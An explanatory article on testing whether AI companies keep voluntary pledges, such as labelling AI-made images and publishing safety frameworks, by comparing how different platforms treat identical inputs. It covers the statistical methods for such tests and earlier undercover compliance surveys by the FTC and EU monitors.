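# Using Cross-Platform Discrepancies to Audit Compliance with Voluntary AI Commitments

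## Voluntary AI pledges and why outsiders test them

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. AI companies have made many since 2023, including promises to mark the images their products generate, publish safety tests, deal with deceptive fakes of politicians on their platforms and hold back models whose risks they cannot control. In most cases, nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep these promises.

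Researchers and journalists can check some of these promises from outside by putting the same image, question, complaint or web page in several venues and comparing what happens. A venue is any place where outsiders can observe a company's conduct, such as a social network, an app, a complaint form, a published report or an API (the interface through which developers' programs send requests to a model). A discrepancy is a difference in how two venues treat the same input.

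The method can test only conduct that leaves evidence outside the company, such as whether a picture on a social network carries a label. It cannot show which employees have access to an unreleased model.

### The main pledges

The first large set of pledges came from the White House. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

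Much of the wording of the eight commitments is too general to test. The fifth, on AI-made audio and images, is more concrete. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "develop tools or APIs to determine if a particular piece of content" came from their own system. A tester can generate a picture with a company's product and check whether the same company's tool recognises it.

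Before calling a failure a broken promise, the tester has to establish whether the pledge's wording covers the venue and input under test. The July 2023 promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the benchmarks. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) used each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark instead. Both versions also exclude content that people can readily distinguish from reality, so an unmarked cartoon from an old image generator would not violate either one.

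The next pledge, on elections, was the AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 signatories that day, and the Munich Security Conference's page about the accord now lists 27. They include developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, and platforms where people share what those models produce, such as Meta, Snap, TikTok and X.

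The signatories committed to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-made audio, video and images. Software can find this information in a file even when a viewer can't see it, so a tester can check for it by inspecting the file. If the tester finds nothing, it is harder to tell whether the company broke its commitment, because a company can work toward something for a long time and "as appropriate" leaves the judgement to the company. The signatories also excluded research demonstrations and products meant mainly for other businesses, so it is debatable whether a developers' API counts. Because they committed to these steps only "through 2024", a test run in 2025 can show whether a practice continued after the commitment ended, but this is not a test of compliance.

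The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments three months later, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 initial signatories, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

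These organisations promised to show how they met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Few pledges are easier to test, because outsiders can check whether each company published a document by the deadline. Checking whether the documents contain what the companies promised takes much longer. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

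Membership of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) also looks like a pledge, though a weak one. The coalition runs the standard for Content Credentials, signed information attached to a media file that records how the file was made. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in February 2021. According to the dates in C2PA's *News*, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, and TikTok moved up to it in July 2026. The committee now has 11 members. There are two lower membership tiers, and C2PA's *Membership* lists X in the lowest.

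Joining C2PA does not commit a company to using its standard. The Joint Development Foundation, the coalition's legal parent, stated in an earlier version of the membership agreement that no member is "obligated to announce or market any products or services" based on the project. A company can also build the standard into its products without joining, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. A membership list is therefore poor evidence of whether a company's products use the standard.

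Companies sometimes make firmer promises when they join. When OpenAI joined its steering committee in May 2024, C2PA (2024) announced that the company planned to attach Content Credentials to videos from its Sora model "when the model is ready to be deployed to the public". According to the same announcement, OpenAI was already attaching them to images from DALL·E 3 in both ChatGPT and the API. A tester can therefore request the same picture in each and compare the files.

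Many of the most testable promises are in companies' announcements about their own products. Meta explains in *Labeling AI Content* that in May 2024 it began labelling more images, video and audio when it detected industry-standard signs of AI or when the uploader disclosed that AI was used. Anyone can test this by uploading a picture that carries such a sign and checking whether the label appears.

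Other announcements are much harder to use. TikTok has labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), but that count doesn't show how many AI-made videos went unlabelled. Judging a labelling promise requires the compliance rate, which is the share of covered test cases in which the company gave the promised treatment. A tester can estimate this rate by uploading 100 marked videos and counting how many get labelled.

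The newest pledge dates from September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the Trump administration (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four-point plan is built around independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

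### Why compliance is hard to see

A voluntary pledge sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how a company may, as a result, announce that it is taking part but change nothing, carry out only some of the measures, or carry them out in a way that nobody can verify. The announcement alone can give the public the impression that something has changed.

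Most pledges also have no monitor. The White House commitments of 2023 called for some third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report that PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, likewise called the elections accord entirely unenforceable and said it provided no way to gauge the signatories' progress.

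Only the sixth of the eight White House commitments, on publishing the capabilities and limits of new models, obliges companies to make information public. Wang and colleagues, who scored sixteen companies on all eight, acknowledge that a company may therefore keep a promise without ever publishing evidence of it. Companies can have good reasons for silence, since details of how they guard their models could help a thief, and some information belongs partly to governments or other companies. But outsiders can't tell a company that complies quietly from one that does nothing. The Seoul signatories and the elections signatories did promise some transparency, though largely on terms that let each company decide what to release.

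Companies can also weaken their pledges after signing them, so a compliance check made in the month of the announcement can be out of date a year later. A third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The 2026 commitment goes further than its predecessors because an auditor with access to a company's records could see what outsiders cannot. But it is still voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

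### Kinds of test

Four terms describe most of what outside testers do. They come from social science and market research, and they overlap.

- An audit study is a test in which researchers send matched inputs to a system or organisation and compare the outcomes. For example, a letting agent receives two emails asking to view the same flat, identical except for the sender's surname.
- A mystery shopper is a tester who poses as an ordinary customer or user. A hotel chain might pay someone to book a room, stay the night and report on the service, without telling the staff.
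- A field experiment is a test in a real setting, outside a laboratory, in which the tester chooses the conditions. A supermarket runs one when it moves the fruit next to the tills in ten branches, leaves it at the back in ten others and compares sales.
- A natural experiment is a comparison in which an outside event creates the difference in conditions and the researcher does not. If one town raises its parking charges and the next town does not, an economist can compare what happens to their shops.

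Most of the tests described below are field experiments, because the tester chooses the conditions, such as which picture to upload, which form to fill in and which accounts to use. Many are also audit studies, and in several the testers act as mystery shoppers, because a company that recognised a test might treat it with unusual care. Natural experiments are rarer because they depend on events that testers can't arrange, such as a new law taking effect in one country but not in another.

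The word "audit" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors, who will work for them. A researcher running an audit study has no contract or inside access and sees only what any customer or user could see.

Some checks involve reading documents rather than running experiments. A researcher can check a company's website to see whether it published its safety framework, and can compare several companies by reading their documents side by side. In these checks, the venue is the published report, and the common input is a list of questions that the researcher answers for every document.

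### Four comparisons

Whatever the type of test, the tester needs two or more venues to compare. There are four main ways to choose them:

- between companies: ask several companies' image generators for the same picture and check which files carry a mark;
- between one company's products: put the same question about voting to a company's chatbot and to its API;
- between routes into one platform: report the same fake nude to a social network through its copyright form and through its form for nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, shared without the consent of the person shown);
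- before and after a change: send an image tool the same requests in the week before a company announces new limits and in the week after.

The choice of comparison affects how many things vary besides the company's conduct. Two companies may have signed different pledges, or the same pledge with different scopes, as the July and September signatories of the White House commitments did. Two products from one company fall under the same signature, but the pledge may cover the consumer app and exclude the version sold to businesses. When someone reports the same picture through two complaint forms on one platform, the company, platform and picture stay the same, so a different outcome has fewer possible explanations. When someone compares the same product over time, the company may have changed several things in the same week.

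### Promises that leave no trace outside

None of these comparisons helps with a promise that a company keeps or breaks entirely in private. In the third White House commitment, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by restricting staff access and running a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders cannot test this themselves and can only read what each company has chosen to publish about its security.

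Some of the actions covered by the Seoul commitments are public, and some are not. Companies publish their safety frameworks, but a company that decided to hold back a dangerous model might never mention it. If the company released the model instead, outsiders would see the release but might not see the test results that should have stopped it.

The December 2026 deadlines divide in the same way. By the end of that month, each company is to announce a roadmap for its safety controls, and anyone will be able to check whether it has done so. Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety, but outsiders will know only what the company, its auditor or the government tells them about that team.

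## What a difference in treatment can and cannot prove

Suppose a social network has promised to label AI-made pictures. A tester uploads one and no label appears, but a rival network labels the same file. This discrepancy suggests that the first network could have labeled it too, but it does not prove that the network broke its promise, because the promise may not cover that kind of file.

### The compliance rate and the gap

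It helps to record each result as a number. For input i in venue v:

Y(i, v) = 1 if the venue gave the promised treatment, and 0 if it did not.

What counts as treatment depends on the pledge. It could be labeling a picture, or removing a fake nude within two days of a complaint.

A venue's compliance rate is then the average of Y over the inputs that the pledge covers there. If the pledge covers 80 of the tester's 100 pictures and the network labels 60 of them, the network's compliance rate is 75%. The other 20 pictures don't count. A breach therefore requires both that the pledge covers the input in that venue and that Y is 0.

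The gap compares two venues on the same set of inputs:

gap = (average of Y in venue A) − (average of Y in venue B)

If the pledge covers every input in both venues, the gap is the difference between their compliance rates.

The tester needs the compliance rate to judge whether a company kept its pledge. The rate required depends on the pledge's wording. A single unlabelled picture breaks a promise to label every AI-made picture. The elections signatories promised to attach information "as appropriate", and no particular rate would settle whether a company had done that.

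A difference in treatment is evidence that the company could have kept its pledge. The company might explain a poor result by saying that nobody can reliably detect AI-generated images. That explanation is much weaker if another platform labelled the same images, and weaker still if the same company runs both platforms. A rival's success is slightly weaker evidence, because the rival may have built the image generator and so know exactly what to look for.

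A small gap does not show compliance. If two networks have both promised to label every AI-made picture and each labels 10% of them, the gap is zero and both are in breach. A study of hiring shows how equal treatment can mislead. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, half with White-sounding names and half with African-American-sounding ones. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of the job ads, but in nearly all of those cases they called nobody back.

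### What each comparison holds fixed

The four main comparisons leave different explanations open for a gap.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | The input, and the date if the tester uploads everywhere at once | The pledge and its scope, the technology, the budget, the users |
| Between one company's products | The input, the company and its signature | Whether the pledge covers both products, the model version, the filters around the model |
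| Between routes into one platform | The input, the company and the platform | The law behind each route, the questions on the form, the staff or software that handles it |
| Before and after a change | The input, the company and the product | Everything else that changed in the meantime |

Even when comparing two reporting routes on one platform, it is hard to change only the route. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported AI-made nudes to X through its copyright form and its form for nonconsensual nudity. They wanted the two messages to be almost identical, but X asked for more information after a brief copyright message in a trial run, so they had to add legal wording to the copyright reports. They also sent those reports a week later than the others. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a big gap in how X responded, though either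 could contribute to a small one.

Random assignment is the usual way to rule out such explanations. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names to CVs. Employers called back 9.65% of the CVs with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the others. Since the two groups of CVs were otherwise alike on average, only the names could explain the difference.

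A tester cannot assign Meta's software to TikTok or choose at random which companies sign a pledge. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes a related problem with what it calls a scraping audit, in which a researcher sends a platform repeated queries and records the results. Without random assignment or any deliberate change in conditions, the researcher will struggle to work out what caused the results. Sending one picture to two networks improves on this by holding the picture constant, but the tester still has no control over how the networks differ. The test can show that the networks treated the picture differently, but not why.

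The compliance rate doesn't have this weakness. If a network promised a label and none appeared, the promise failed, whatever the cause.

Tests of pledges also need more data on each company than older audit studies did, because they may conclude that a named company broke its promise. Sandvig and colleagues point out that the housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, rather than judging any particular landlord. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise sent each employer at most four CVs, which was enough to study the labour market. Four would be far too few to accuse one employer, who might have called back one applicant and not another by chance.

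### Comparing signatories with non-signatories

A company can keep a pledge that made no difference, because it would have done the same thing anyway. To find out whether a pledge changed conduct, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the same treatment before and after the pledge, among companies that signed and companies that did not:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

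Suppose the signatories labelled 20% of test pictures before the pledge and 50% after it, while the non-signatories went from 10% to 25%. The signatories improved by 30 points and the others by 15, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 15 points. Subtracting the non-signatories' improvement removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as better detection software.

This works only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the pledge. That is hard to believe for voluntary pledges, because companies choose whether to sign. A company that has already built a labelling tool and plans to launch it in the spring has good reason to sign a labelling pledge in the winter. Its labelling rate will jump in the spring with or without the pledge, but the formula will count the whole jump as an effect of the pledge.

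The formula can also understate the pledge's effect. A company that is behind its rivals might sign to deflect criticism, or non-signatories might copy the signatories to keep up. Researchers can check whether the two groups were moving in parallel for some time before the pledge, but this would not reveal a product launch that one group had already planned.

The hiring study offers some evidence that a voluntary declaration may reveal little about an employer's conduct. In 29% of the job ads, the employer stated that it was an "Equal Opportunity Employer". Bertrand and Mullainathan found that these employers favoured White-sounding names at least as much as the others did. But they measured conduct only once, so nobody can tell from their data whether the declaration changed anything. These employers might have favoured White-sounding names even more before they adopted it. They may also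 attract more African-American applicants, as Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest, which could affect whom they call back.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a tester uploads the same 100 AI-made images to platforms A and B, which have both promised to label such images.

| | B labels | B does not label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labels | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A does not label | 5 | 35 | 40 |
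| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

A labels 60 images and B labels 35, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a gap like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 65 images that the platforms treated alike, since those images give no indication of which platform labels more. That leaves 35 discordant pairs, which are the images that only one platform labelled. If the platforms were equally likely to label an image, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about half would favour each platform. Here 30 favour A and 5 favour B. The test statistic is the squared difference between these counts, divided by their sum:

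(30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 625 / 35 ≈ 17.9

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that high less than 5% of the time. Chance would produce a value of 17.9 or more only about twice in 100,000 tries.

This formula is an approximation. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares it with several alternatives, including an "exact" version that adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The paper finds the exact version so conservative that it often misses real differences, and recommends the mid-p version, which corrects for this by subtracting part of the probability of the observed result. In the 9,595 scenarios tested, the mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%. The simple formula's rate sometimes did, but never went above 5.4%.

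The tester should also report how precisely the test measured the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference between the two scores for each input. For the 100 images, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 36 points. If the tester had sent a different set of 100 images to each platform and found the same two rates, the interval would have been wider, about 12 to 38 points. Using the same images removes some of the noise from some images being easier to detect than others.

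B looks much worse than A so far, but the tester then sorts the images by file format. Both platforms can read the AI marks in 50 of the files, and only A can read them in the other 50.

| | A labels | B labels | Only A labels | Only B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 files whose marks both platforms read | 33 | 35 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 files whose marks only A reads | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

B does slightly better than A on the files that both platforms can read, but the difference is well within what chance would produce (McNemar's test gives (3 − 5)²/8 = 0.5). The whole gap comes from the other format.

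A headline gap of 25 points therefore reflects how many files of each format the tester uploaded as much as it reflects the platforms. With 90 files that both platforms can read and 10 that only A can read, the same labelling rates would produce a gap of about 2 points. With the proportions reversed, the gap would be about 48 points.

How well B kept its promise depends on which images the pledge covers. If both pledges cover every AI-made image, A's compliance rate is 60% and B's is 35%. If each pledge covers only images whose marks the platform can read, A's rate is still 60%, but B's is 70% (35 out of 50), so B has the better record. Neither platform has fully kept its promise under either reading.

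Meta's promise to label images in which it detects signs of AI is of this narrower kind. A platform can reduce what such a promise covers by building a worse detector. The gap doesn't prove a breach, but since A labelled 27 of the files that B could not read, B would find it hard to argue that no platform could read them. Critics could reasonably say that B's promise was too narrow, but that is a different complaint from saying that B broke it.

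### Several posts from one account

McNemar's test assumes that each image's result is independent of the others. If the tester uploads all 100 images to B from one new account and B's software has flagged that account as suspicious, B might handle every image differently because of the flag. The 100 results would then be evidence about only one account.

Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. A common formula for the number of independent results they are worth is:

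effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of results, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Qiwei and colleagues reported 25 pictures on X through each form, five from each of five accounts. X appeared to handle copyright complaints in batches, removing all the pictures of one invented woman within minutes of each other. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes for pictures from the same account, is 0.5, the 25 reports give about as much information as 8 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they give as much as 5.

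Ignoring clusters makes a result look more certain than it is. On one reading test for AI models, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, could be over three times larger once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should make this adjustment only if they sampled by group or assigned conditions by group. Otherwise, it can exaggerate the uncertainty. Qiwei and colleagues assigned the complaint form by account, so their design calls for an adjustment.

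A tester could avoid much of the problem by using both forms for pictures from the same account, but a report through one form could then affect the result of the other. X temporarily suspended all five accounts that Qiwei and colleagues reported for copyright infringement. If those accounts had also held pictures reported through the other form, the suspensions could have hidden those pictures too, and a tester might have mistaken their disappearance for a successful complaint.

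### When the promised treatment never appears

Qiwei and colleagues reported 25 pictures to X as nonconsensual nudity, and X removed none of them during the three weeks they watched. The true removal rate for such reports could still be above zero. If X removed 5% of pictures reported this way, a sample of 25 would have no removals more than a quarter of the time.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes in n independent tries. At 95% confidence, it is:

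upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 complaints, the upper bound on the removal rate is 11.3%. If those complaints carry only as much information as 5 independent ones, the bound rises to 45.1%. Even a 45% chance of removal would be poor for someone trying to get a fake nude taken down, but it is much higher than the zero implied by "X never removes these pictures".

A tester can use the same formula to plan how many trials to run. The tester needs 59 independent failures in a row to show that a platform gives the promised treatment less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show that the rate is below 1%.

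### Systems that vary from one run to the next

Many AI systems can give different answers when the same request is repeated. If a tester sends a question once to a chatbot's app and once to its API, and only one of them refuses, the difference could be due to chance.

The variation can be large. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search engines, found that the sources an engine cited for the same question overlapped by only 34–42% from one day to the next. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit's AI search feature three times each. They found that most of the variation arose when the system retrieved posts, before it wrote the answer.

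Developers can often lower a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its wording is, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites an audit in which 9–28% of decisions changed between runs even with the temperature at zero. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour. A pledge about a consumer product is about what users get at the normal setting.

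The better solution is to repeat each request and let Y be the share of runs in which the system gave the promised treatment. *Don't Measure Once* recommends at least seven or eight runs per question each day. This is only a rough guide, since the number needed depends on what the tester is measuring and how precise the estimate has to be.

Repeating questions reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Miller works through a case with yes-or-no scores and questions that range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce the variance by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few repeats, a tester with a fixed budget usually gains more by adding new questions.

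The choice of questions can also bias the result. *Ask Again* (2026) found that AI search engines gave more stable answers to questions written by researchers than to questions from other collections, including one drawn from real users' chats. A tester who writes all the questions may therefore underestimate how much a system varies in ordinary use.

One useful check is to compare a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this in what it calls a null test. The tester collects two batches of answers from the same app and calculates the gap between them. Both batches come from the same system, so any gap is noise. If the app typically differs from itself by 6 points, a 5-point gap between the app and the API is little evidence of a real difference.

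Testers also have to decide whether each answer counts as the promised treatment, and they often use another AI model to do this. Its judgements may depend on which model they choose and how they word its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored this dependence were 53–70% too small in two applications, one on safety and one on ideology. Tests that compare whole distributions of text, instead of sorting answers into yes and no, need other methods.

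### Real photos labelled as AI

If a tester uploaded only AI-made pictures, a platform could reach a compliance rate of 100% by labelling every picture as AI-made, even though its labels would be useless. To catch this, the tester also needs to upload real photos and count how many the platform labels as AI-made (false positives).

Suppose a platform labels 90% of AI-made pictures and 40% of real photos. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures in someone's feed are AI-made, the platform will label 90 of those and 360 of the 900 real photos. Only 90 of the 450 labelled pictures, or one in five, will be AI-made.

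False positives can also distort the gap between two platforms. A platform that labels pictures indiscriminately will score higher than a cautious one in any test that uses only AI-made pictures, and the difference will be statistically significant under McNemar's test. Labelling a real photo may not break a promise to label AI-made ones, since the promise may not cover real photos. Testers should therefore report the false positive rate alongside the compliance rate, without combining them.

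## Undercover tests before AI

Outsiders tested voluntary promises long before 2023. From 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent teenagers to buy games, films and music that industry codes classed as unsuitable for them. From 2016, civil society groups in the European Union reported hate speech to social networks that had promised to review such reports quickly. Both programmes ran for years and published their figures. Volkswagen had a legal duty rather than a pledge to meet, but its diesel cars show how a company can pass a test by recognising it.

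### Teenagers in American shops

The American entertainment industries rate their own products. An M rating means a game is for people aged 17 and over, and an R rating means cinemas should not admit anyone under 17 without a parent or guardian. The music industry's Parental Advisory Label warns of explicit lyrics but sets no age. Each shop or cinema decided for itself whether to turn a child away.

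The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes how a contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds across the country for the survey. Their parents drove them to an assigned shop or cinema but stayed out of the transaction. The teenagers tried to buy a particular kind of product, then sent in a receipt and answered questions, such as whether anyone had asked their age. In 2009, they made 1,250 attempts, 250 for each of five products, in 49 states and Washington, DC. Earlier rounds were smaller. The FTC sent teenagers to 899 shops and cinemas in 2003 and, in its fourth survey, to 406 shops for games alone.

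The table shows the percentage of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The FTC published the figures for the winter of 2010–11, and in 2013 it published those for the spring of 2012.

| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
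| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Unrated DVDs of R-rated films | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |
| CDs with the advisory label | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

Some chains treated requests from the same teenagers very differently depending on the product. The next table gives the percentage of purchase attempts that succeeded at Target and Walmart. The earliest figures are from the FTC (2008), and Walmart's 2012 figure for games is from Consumerist's *Hey Kids… This Mystery Shopper Report Tells You Which Stores Will Probably* (2013).

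| Chain and product | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, M-rated games | 29 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Target, R-rated DVDs | 65 | 65 | 61 | 51 |
| Walmart, M-rated games | 18 | 21 | 20 | 25 |
| Walmart, R-rated DVDs | 25 | 35 | 27 | 22 |

The chains' own policies probably explain much of this. In 2009, all eight of the big game retailers that the FTC surveyed had a policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s, and seven had tills that prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Only three of the seven big DVD retailers, including Walmart, had a policy on R-rated or unrated DVDs. Target had no such policy, so it broke no promise of its own when it sold these DVDs to teenagers, although its record on games shows that it could refuse underage buyers.

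Stores did not always follow their own policies. Kmart and Borders both had a policy against selling explicit CDs to under-17s, and Kmart's tills prompted cashiers to check. In 2009, Kmart still sold the CDs to 67% of the teenage undercover shoppers and Borders to 71%, about the same as Best Buy (72%), which had no such policy.

The figures for single chains are much less precise than the national ones. The FTC singled out Toys "R" Us in 2009 because 8 of the 18 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game there succeeded (44%). With so few attempts, the chain's true rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

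### Why sales to teenagers fell

Public testing probably helped, because companies dislike appearing near the bottom of a government table. *FTC Survey*, by the Entertainment Merchants Association, the trade group for shops that sell films and games, reports that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results.

But testing alone can't explain the improvement, because the FTC tested music shops too. Between 2000 and 2009, the share of teenagers who could buy an M-rated game fell from 85% to 20%, while the share who could buy an explicit CD fell only from 85% to 72%. Game retailers had done more than music retailers in that time. Most had adopted policies and till prompts and joined a council that sent its own mystery shoppers to members' stores twice a year. Stores turned the council's shoppers away 80% of the time in November 2008, which matches the FTC's result. The FTC's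 publicity may have pushed the retailers into taking these steps, but the surveys had no untested group of shops for comparison.

Retailers also had reason to fear legislation. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in June 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Shops may have become stricter to show that such laws were unnecessary. If so, they did not relax right after the ruling, since the sales rate for games was 13% both before and after it.

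Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey. Until 2006, the teenagers went to the nearest shop. From 2008, the FTC assigned visits roughly in proportion to each chain's market share, which meant more visits to big chains. The FTC (2007) had already found that compliance in game sales was improving mainly at national chains, so this change alone would have lowered the average.

This could have made a large difference. In the fourth survey, 306 of the 406 game shops belonged to national retailers and 100 were local or regional. Teenagers managed to buy a game in 42% of the 406 shops, or about 170. Even if all 100 local and regional shops sold them one, about 70 of the national ones, or 23%, must have too. The national chains would then have improved only from 23% to 20% by 2008. That assumption is extreme, and their real improvement was probably much larger, but the headline fall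 from 42% to 20% overstates it.

The FTC also found a gap in online sales that its visits to shops could not reveal. In 2009, it tested whether a customer could order an M-rated game from six retailers' websites with a gift card, which anyone could buy with cash. All six allowed it. Three asked the customer to certify their age, but a child could lie. Parents could therefore infer little about the websites from the retailers' good record in shops.

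### Hate speech reports from two kinds of user

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review the majority of valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and to remove the content if it broke the law or their own rules. Other companies joined later. To check compliance, civil society groups and a few public bodies looked for posts they considered illegal, reported them and recorded how the companies responded. Each monitoring round lasted about six weeks.

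The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) gives the results of the fifth round, held in late 2019, in which the groups sent 4,364 reports. Fact sheets with the same title from 2021 and 2022 cover the next two rounds, in which the groups sent 4,543 and 3,634 reports.

| Platform | Removed, 2019 (%) | Removed, 2021 (%) | Removed, 2022 (%) | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2019 (%) | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2021 (%) | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2022 (%) |
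|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 87.6 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 95.7 | 81.5 | 63.8 |
| Instagram | 42.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 91.8 | 62.4 | 56.9 |
| TikTok | – | 80.1 | 60.2 | – | 82.5 | 91.7 |
| Twitter | 35.9 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 54.3 |
| YouTube | 79.7 | 58.8 | 90.4 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 83.3 |

Every platform in the table kept the 24-hour promise in every round because the promise covered only a majority of reports. Facebook still kept it when its rate fell from 96% to 64%.

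The removal rates are harder to interpret. A rate below 100% is not in itself a breach, because the companies had not promised to remove everything the groups reported and sometimes disagreed with them about whether a post was illegal. In 2022, Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received and Instagram 16.4%, but YouTube disputed only 3%.

The groups sent some reports through the ordinary form that any user can fill in, and others through channels open only to "trusted flaggers", organisations that a platform recognises as experts. In the second round, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, platforms removed 56.5% of the posts reported through ordinary channels and 65.6% of those reported through trusted ones. The gap fell to 4.8 percentage points in 2018, then was 16.2 in 2019, 13.5 in 2021 and 25.4 in 2022.

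Trusted flaggers were also more likely to get an answer. In 2022, YouTube replied to 70% of their reports and 8% of ordinary users' reports. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) describes how Instagram sent some ordinary users an automatic message saying it could not review their report because it was receiving too many. A test that used only trusted channels would have missed this and made the platforms' treatment of the public look better than it was.

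The size of the gap is less reliable than its existence, because the two channels did not receive the same posts. Organisations often reported a post as ordinary users first, then reported it again through the trusted channel if the platform left it up. The trusted channel therefore received many posts that platforms had already declined to remove, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

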